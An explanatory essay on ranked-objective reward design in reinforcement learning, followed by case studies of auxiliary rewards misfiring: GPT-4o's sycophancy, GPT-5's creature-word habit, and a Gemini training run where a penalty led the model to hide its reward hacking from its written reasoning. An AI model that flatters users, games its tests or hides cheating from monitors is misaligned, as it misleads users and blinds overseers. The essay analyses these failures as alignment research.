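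The policy-gradient version turns each higher-priority objective into a constraint. With two objectives, it maximises the second while keeping the first within a tolerance of its best achievable value, using multipliers like those in the previous two sections. The designer doesn't have to choose a limit for the first objective, because training finds the best achievable value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies, but only under demanding conditions. For the Q-value version, the tolerance must be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions, which a designer can't know in advance. Read literally, this condition also excludes exact ties, since a tie makes the smallest difference zero. But a lower-priority objective matters only when actions tie, so the condition presumably refers to the smallest nonzero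 difference.

A larger tolerance can reduce the return on a higher objective. If every action gives up as much as $\tau$, the discounted losses add up to

$$\tau + \gamma\tau + \gamma^2\tau + \dots = \frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.1 per action can reduce the return by $0.1/(1-\gamma) = 10$ units. Skalse and colleagues prove this bound only for the top two objectives. To keep the total loss within $\delta$, Wray and colleagues apply the same formula and allow each action a slack of only $(1-\gamma)\delta$.

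Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained methods on the CartSafe, GridNav and Intersection tasks. In GridNav, their deep Q-learning version was the safest method but earned no reward. The idle robot behaves the same way, but this result alone can't show whether the priority order or poor training was responsible.

### Thresholds that create ties

The idea of creating ties on purpose goes back to the 1990s. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, note that a second criterion is most useful when the main problem has several optimal solutions. Their example is a hungry ass standing between two plates of food. If it goes to one plate, someone may steal the food from the other, so it stays put and starves.

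They solve this by capping the value of eating at the amount the ass needs to survive. All policies that provide at least that amount then tie on eating, and the ass can choose the one that loses the fewest plates. Without the cap, eating slightly more would outweigh any number of stolen plates.

A designer specifies a threshold as a fixed value, such as "I need to get there in 30 minutes", and a tolerance as an acceptable loss relative to the best result, such as a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest one (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024, *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*).

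If a policy can meet every objective's threshold at once, the order of the objectives makes no difference, and the problem is an ordinary constrained one. The order matters only when the thresholds conflict, because it determines which ones to give up. An algorithm could therefore solve a series of constrained problems, adding one threshold at a time in order of importance until no policy can meet them all.

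### Agents that never reach the goal

The usual algorithm for thresholds is a form of Q-learning that filters actions by each objective in order of priority. Tercan and Prabhu show that it can fail even in a tiny maze where the first objective is to reach the goal and the second is to avoid bad tiles. The direct route takes two moves and crosses a bad tile, while a safe detour takes four.

Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. At the start, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the detour is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$. A designer who wants the agent to take the detour has three options, none of which works.

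- **A threshold of 1.** Only the final move into the goal is worth this much. Before that, the agent compares moves on the first objective alone, so it takes the direct route and neglects the bad tile.
- **A threshold of 0.729, applied when choosing actions.** The detour is now acceptable. But next to the goal, bumping into a wall and staying put is worth 0.9, which is also above the threshold. It is as safe as entering the goal, so the agent may stay there forever.
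- **A tolerance.** It must be at least $0.9 - 0.729 = 0.171$ to permit the detour, but below $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ to rule out bumping into the wall.

The agent can get stuck because each Q-value is calculated as if the agent will behave well from the next step onwards. Wasting one move therefore lowers the Q-value only slightly, but the agent can waste another move at the next step for the same reason. The general loss bound does not rule this out, since a tolerance of 0.171 permits a loss of up to 1.71, which is more than the whole reward for reaching the goal.

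Wray and colleagues' smaller slack prevents the repeated waste but also rules out the detour. If the designer accepts a total loss of 0.2, each action may give up only 0.02. The detour loses 0.171, which is within the total, but it loses all of that in a single decision and so exceeds the per-action limit. Tercan and Prabhu observe that slacks that guarantee a limit on total loss are generally too tight to express what users want.

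Some tolerance works in this maze if $\gamma$ is below about 0.62. For example, when $\gamma = 0.5$, any tolerance from 0.375 up to 0.5 gives the intended route. But with this $\gamma$, a reward ten steps away is worth only about 0.001, so the agent would struggle in a larger maze.

Another problem appears in a longer maze with four rows of bad tiles, two with a penalty of 5 and two with a penalty of 4. Avoiding any row takes two extra moves, so a designer might reasonably want the agent to avoid only the worse rows. If the threshold is low enough to allow a detour at the start, the agent also takes every later detour. A tolerance large enough to allow a detour near the goal also leads the agent to take every earlier one, because earlier delays reduce the discounted return by less.

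The researchers tried using the first objective again to break ties on the second. This addressed the problem of getting stuck, but it required another threshold, and success was very sensitive to the values of both thresholds. Earlier experiments may have missed the problem because they used the deep sea treasure benchmark, where the second objective is to save time and so already rewards the submarine for finishing.

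### Protecting the higher objectives during each update

Tercan and Prabhu's main alternative avoids Q-values and works with policy gradients.

1. The software finds the most important objective that is still below its threshold, or takes the last objective if all the others have met theirs.
2. It calculates the change in the policy's parameters that would improve this objective fastest.
3. If that change would harm a more important objective, the software adjusts its direction until it no longer does.
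4. If no such direction exists, training stops.

In step 3, the method requires the new direction to slightly improve the higher-priority objectives, by an amount the designer sets as an angle. A direction that only keeps them level isn't safe enough, because a step along it can still lower them, just as a step in any direction from the top of a round hill leads down.

In a maze where avoiding bad tiles came first and speed second, seven of ten runs found a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. When reaching the goal came first and avoiding bad tiles second, only four of ten did. The method can therefore solve problems that the Q-learning version cannot, but not reliably. In a third test with six objectives, success depended heavily on the angle, so the designer still has to tune a sensitive setting.

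### When can a weight imitate the order?

In a finite problem, a small enough weight gives the same result as a strict order. Let $g$ be the gap between the best main return and the next-best different one, and let $D$ be the difference between the highest and lowest auxiliary returns. The auxiliary term can then never make up for a loss on the main objective if

$$w\,D < g$$

If two policies tie on the main objective, the auxiliary term decides between them, just as in a lexicographic order. For the robot, $g = 30$ and $D = 80$, so any weight below 0.375 is safe. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the robot sprints at every weight below 2/3. Any weight above 3 makes it idle, as it would if cost came first.

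To calculate $g$, the designer needs to know the returns of the best policies, which training is supposed to find. The gap can also be extremely small. Suppose the robot had a fifth policy with a task return of 99.999 and a cost of 10. To keep sprint as the best policy, the weight would have to be below about 0.000014. Most designers would give up 0.001 units of return to save 70 units of energy, so the small gap that makes a strict order hard to imitate in this case also makes it undesirable.

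A tiny weight can also make the auxiliary term too weak to learn from, because noise in the main return hides it. Group normalisation partly avoids this in language-model training. When all the responses in a group tie on the main reward, normalisation cancels the auxiliary term's weight, which resembles applying a lexicographic order within the group. But the tied responses may all be wrong, even though a better policy would solve the problem.

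With continuous actions, there may be no positive weight small enough to reproduce a strict priority order. Suppose a robot's main return at speed $v$ is $1-(1-v)^2$ and its energy cost is $v$. Putting the main objective first gives a speed of 1. With a weight of $w$ on energy, the best speed is $1-w/2$, which is below 1 for every positive weight.

Orders with thresholds or tolerances are even harder to imitate with weights, because they can select policies such as jog. Tercan and Prabhu add that even when suitable weights exist, finding them may require knowing the rewards of all possible outcomes in advance.

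### Preferences that no single reward can express

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) examines when preferences require a ranked list of rewards instead of a single number. It starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s about choices between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with probabilities attached. The theorem shows that preferences satisfying four axioms amount to maximising the expected value of a single number.

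- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third lottery into both options, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

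In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that without continuity, preferences still amount to maximising expected value, but the value is a list of numbers compared lexicographically. Shakerinava and colleagues give a simple condition that breaks continuity, which they call Safety First. Under this condition, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe alternative.

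Suppose A and B are safe outcomes worth 100 and 60, and C is the disaster. Continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. Under Safety First, every mixture with any chance of C is worse than B, while A on its own is better, so no mixture matches B.

A single reward can't reproduce this preference. If the disaster is worth −1,000,000, risking it for A has a higher expected reward than B whenever the probability of disaster is below about 0.00004. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

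Shakerinava and colleagues prove that Safety First, the remaining axioms and continuity among safe outcomes together imply exactly two ranked objectives. The agent first maximises the probability of avoiding the disaster, then the expected reward. They also prove that if future rewards are discounted, a finite problem of this kind always has a policy that never randomises and is best from every starting point. Constrained problems lack this guarantee. The robot in the earlier example, for instance, had to mix walking and sprinting.

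These results are compatible with the small-weight argument. The axioms cover every lottery, including ones with arbitrarily small risks, whereas a finite environment has a smallest difference in risk. If that difference is 0.001 and expected rewards vary by at most 100, any penalty above 100,000 puts safety first. In another environment with a smallest difference of 0.0001, the same penalty might be too small. The researchers acknowledge that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

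They also acknowledge that objectives nobody would ever trade off may be uncommon in practice. If every trip carries some risk of a crash, a car that strictly puts safety first will stay parked, however useful the trip, because expected reward matters only when two options are equally safe.

### A reward formula that reverses the order

*EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a language model trained with what the paper calls lexicographic rewards. The model writes research proposals, and a second model checks each one against nine pass/fail items. Five are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, treatment of risks, and method. The four secondary items cover layout, writing, innovation and length. According to the paper, a proposal must satisfy the primary items before the secondary ones count.

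The printed formula does almost the opposite. With $P$ primary items and $S$ secondary items passed, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} P & \text{if } P \ge 4 \\ P + S & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A proposal therefore loses all its secondary points once it passes four primary items.

| Primary items passed | Secondary items passed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
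| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |

A proposal that fails two of the five primary items can outscore one that passes everything, and one that fails all five can tie with one that passes four. The formula doesn't look like a misprint, because the accompanying text gives the same rule. The stated reason is that secondary items provide a fuller signal early in training but would dilute the primary ones later. The software may still have used a different formula.

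Either of two small changes would restore the priority. Swapping the two cases would create a hard gate, with secondary items counting only after four primary ones. A reward of $P + 0.2S$ would rank individual proposals in strict order, because all four secondary items together would add only 0.8, less than the smallest gap of 1 between different primary scores. The small-weight method is easy to use here because that gap is known.

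The developers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps, with eight attempts at each of five research questions per step. The model wrote a draft, received written feedback and revised it. The table compares the trained and untrained models' revised proposals on 96 test questions. Both models received feedback, and a different model from the one used in training judged the proposals. The table omits layout because nearly every proposal passed it.

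| Item | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 94% | 99% |
| Feasibility | 25% | 31% |
| Problem | 91% | 94% |
| Risk | 19% | 35% |
| Method | 39% | 58% |
| Writing | 92% | 99% |
| Innovation | 41% | 47% |
| Length | 33% | 18% |

The model improved on all five primary items, though the feasibility gain is within the margin of error. The flaw in the formula may have had limited effect because most proposals were too weak to trigger it. The trained model's first drafts passed an average of only 1.5 primary items, so nearly all would have earned the plain sum of the nine scores.

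Revised proposals passed an average of 3.2 primary items. If the items were independent, about a third of these proposals would have passed at least four and lost their secondary points. A proposal that passes three primary items and a typical 2.6 secondary ones gets a reward of 5.6. Passing a fourth primary item would lower that reward to 4, even though the formula was supposed to encourage passing more primary items.

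*EvoIdeator* presents the model's weaker results on innovation and length as an expected result of putting scientific rigour first. But innovation was slightly higher than in the untrained model, and revision lowered length compliance in all five models tested, including the four that never trained on this reward. The paper reports no run with a plain sum or a corrected order, so the experiment can't show whether ranking the objectives helped.

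## What happened when auxiliary signals went wrong in major commercial models?

OpenAI and Google have described three cases in which an auxiliary signal changed a model in ways its developers didn't want. In GPT-4o, several additions together seem to have weakened the main reward. In the GPT-5 series, a reward for style favoured one kind of metaphor over others that were probably just as good. In a small Google training run, a penalty for cheating led the model to mention its cheating less often. DeepSeek-AI's language reward is a useful comparison because its developers measured its drawbacks and accepted them.

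### GPT-4o and flattery

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data, among others. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't explain what that signal measured.

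OpenAI often tests small training adjustments separately and then combines them, so changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes favours the flattering answer by 0.2. The candid answer still leads by 0.3 after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.1 after all three.

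The primary signal can also lose influence without any change to its weight. Under GRPO, a reward's influence depends on how much it varies compared with the total. If the primary signal has a standard deviation of 1 and each new signal has a standard deviation of 0.6, and all the signals are uncorrelated, the primary signal accounts for 74% of the variance in the advantage after one addition and 48% after three. OpenAI didn't say which algorithm it used or how it combined the signals, so these examples show only how such a failure could happen.

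OpenAI notes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the thumbs ratings probably pushed the model directly towards sycophancy as well as diluting the primary signal. OpenAI also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

OpenAI's checks before launch mostly looked good. The company ran its usual automated evaluations and an A/B test, which compares two versions in actual use, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the test partly repeated the signal used in training. A model trained to earn approval should do well on such a test even if its answers have become worse in other ways.

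None of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, but this model could harm ordinary users by agreeing with them. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the user results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, early use had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, consider an optional testing phase for interested users, and treat behaviour and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch.

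The rollback reversed all the changes at once, so it can't show that the thumbs reward caused the problem. OpenAI published no reward weights and no results from training without each change. Even those results might have been hard to interpret. In the example with three changes, removing any one of them would make the candid answer score 0.1 higher than its rival again, so testing each removal separately would make every change look like the cause.

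### Goblins

OpenAI's next case was much less serious, but there was better evidence of its cause. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

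The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. This option accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its responses mentioned "goblin" about 78 times as often as ChatGPT's other responses.

The concentration alone doesn't show that a reward was responsible, because the Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the score difference or the reward's weight.

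There is no obvious reason why a correctness reward would score a metaphor about gravity higher for using a marble than a goblin. If two answers are otherwise equally good, a small difference in the personality reward can determine which one scores higher, as the earlier tie-breaking calculation showed. This is probably what happened here, although OpenAI doesn't report how the other rewards scored the same outputs.

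Raising the weight on correctness would not break such a tie, and lowering the personality reward's weight might not help much either, since group normalisation can cancel the reduction. Correcting the reward's preference for creature words is a more reliable fix.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the personality reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but the model's habit of mentioning creatures also appeared without it. The company tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, a fivefold rise could take mentions from 2 to 10 per thousand responses with the prompt, and from 2 to 10 per hundred thousand without it. The second rate is still low, but it applies to far more of ChatGPT's traffic.

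The reward counted only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But the same network produces answers in every setting, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

OpenAI describes a second route through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers:

1. The personality reward favours playful answers, some of which contain goblins.
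2. The model mentions goblins more often.
3. Some of its outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The model learns to imitate those examples, including the goblins.

Once the word is in the examples, the habit no longer depends on the reward. Supervised fine-tuning usually teaches the model to reproduce the whole answer, including details unrelated to why someone selected it. Removing the reward before the next round of training would therefore leave part of the cause in place.

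GPT-5.5 fits this explanation. OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with those words, and a wider search found unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI identified the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI hasn't reported a training run with the reward but without the reused outputs, which would distinguish the two effects.

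OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped, which OpenAI attributes to retiring the personality. The drop is weak evidence that the training changes worked, because the personality had produced two thirds of the mentions, and retiring it would reduce the total even if the model stayed the same.

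For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI instead added an instruction that bans talk of creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the network, and OpenAI published a command that lets users run Codex without the ban.

OpenAI's audit could identify a suspect reward, but it didn't measure how much of the increase that reward caused. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal framework for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can compare competing explanations.

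### Gemini and the penalty for cheating

The Google case comes from a small training run that was not part of any production model. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google describes how a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached a model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

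The 61% figure is the fall in hacking-related terms, not in the number of hacks that the model openly discussed. If there were 100 hacks at the start and the total rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, the model would have mentioned about 89 hacks at the start and 80 at the end, a drop of only 10%. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. The model must also have used fewer hacking-related terms in other ways, perhaps by discussing each hack more briefly. These counts are only illustrative, because the solution features measure hacking indirectly.

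For example, suppose an honest attempt passes the task's tests 40% of the time and a hack passes 80% of the time. A pass earns 1 point, and a hack mentioned in the reasoning incurs a 0.5-point penalty.

| Attempt | Reward for passing | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Hack, mentioned | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Hack, not mentioned | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

With the penalty, an honest attempt scores higher than an openly discussed hack, but an unmentioned hack still scores highest. Raising the penalty to 5 would lower the middle row to −4.2 and leave the last row unchanged. No weight makes the honest attempt score best, because the term penalises mentioning the hack rather than the hack itself.

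If the software could also detect 10% of unmentioned hacks, honesty would become the best choice once the penalty exceeded 4, since the average loss would then be more than 0.4. But false alarms would incur the same large penalty. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, the penalty would have to exceed 8 to make honesty the best choice, and both kinds of attempt would then have a total below zero.

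Google compared this run with a similar one in which it hid the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate. This supports the view that the penalty caused the decline in hacking-related terms, but it doesn't show whether the penalty also changed how often the model hacked. That would require comparing the hacking rates in the two runs. Hacking might have increased even more without the penalty.

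The result matters because developers read a model's reasoning to find out when it is cheating. If training changes the reasoning but not the cheating, they lose some of that information while their measurements appear to improve. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Other developers have made related mistakes. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how OpenAI built software to search its past training runs and found that grading models had received the written reasoning in some runs for recent models. The review notes that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. Exposure may not have the same effect as Google's penalty, because a grader can receive the reasoning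 without penalizing its contents. OpenAI presented evidence that its mistake had not made its models harder to monitor.

One possible alternative is to stop penalising the hacks that monitors detect. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) confine what a model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, then remove those parameters after training. Because detection carries no penalty, the model gains nothing by hiding a hack. In their experiments this prevented hacks, including ones the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors.

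### A cost that the developers accepted

DeepSeek-AI's language reward also affected written reasoning, but the developers intended that effect. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that the earlier DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched between languages and was often hard to read. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers began with supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, including some from R1-Zero that were carefully filtered and corrected by human annotators. They then used the same reinforcement-learning process as for R1-Zero, with an added reward for avoiding mixed languages.

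Like OpenAI, DeepSeek-AI therefore reused one model's outputs to train another. The 7-billion-parameter model on which they tested the language reward started from the same cleaned examples as DeepSeek-R1, but it still drifted into mixed languages without the reward. This suggests that filtering goblins out of fine-tuning data would not have been enough to keep them out if OpenAI had kept the reward that favoured them.

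The small drop in coding performance that the developers accepted, described earlier, was measured on that smaller model, so the drop for DeepSeek-R1 itself could be different. Still, neither of OpenAI's accounts includes a comparison like this.

*DeepSeek-R1* also shows why developers need a measure separate from the training reward. In another run, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive-programming problems, fell, so the reward alone would have suggested that training was going well. When OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update, it had plenty of evidence that users approved of the answers, but no deployment test for whether flattery was the reason.
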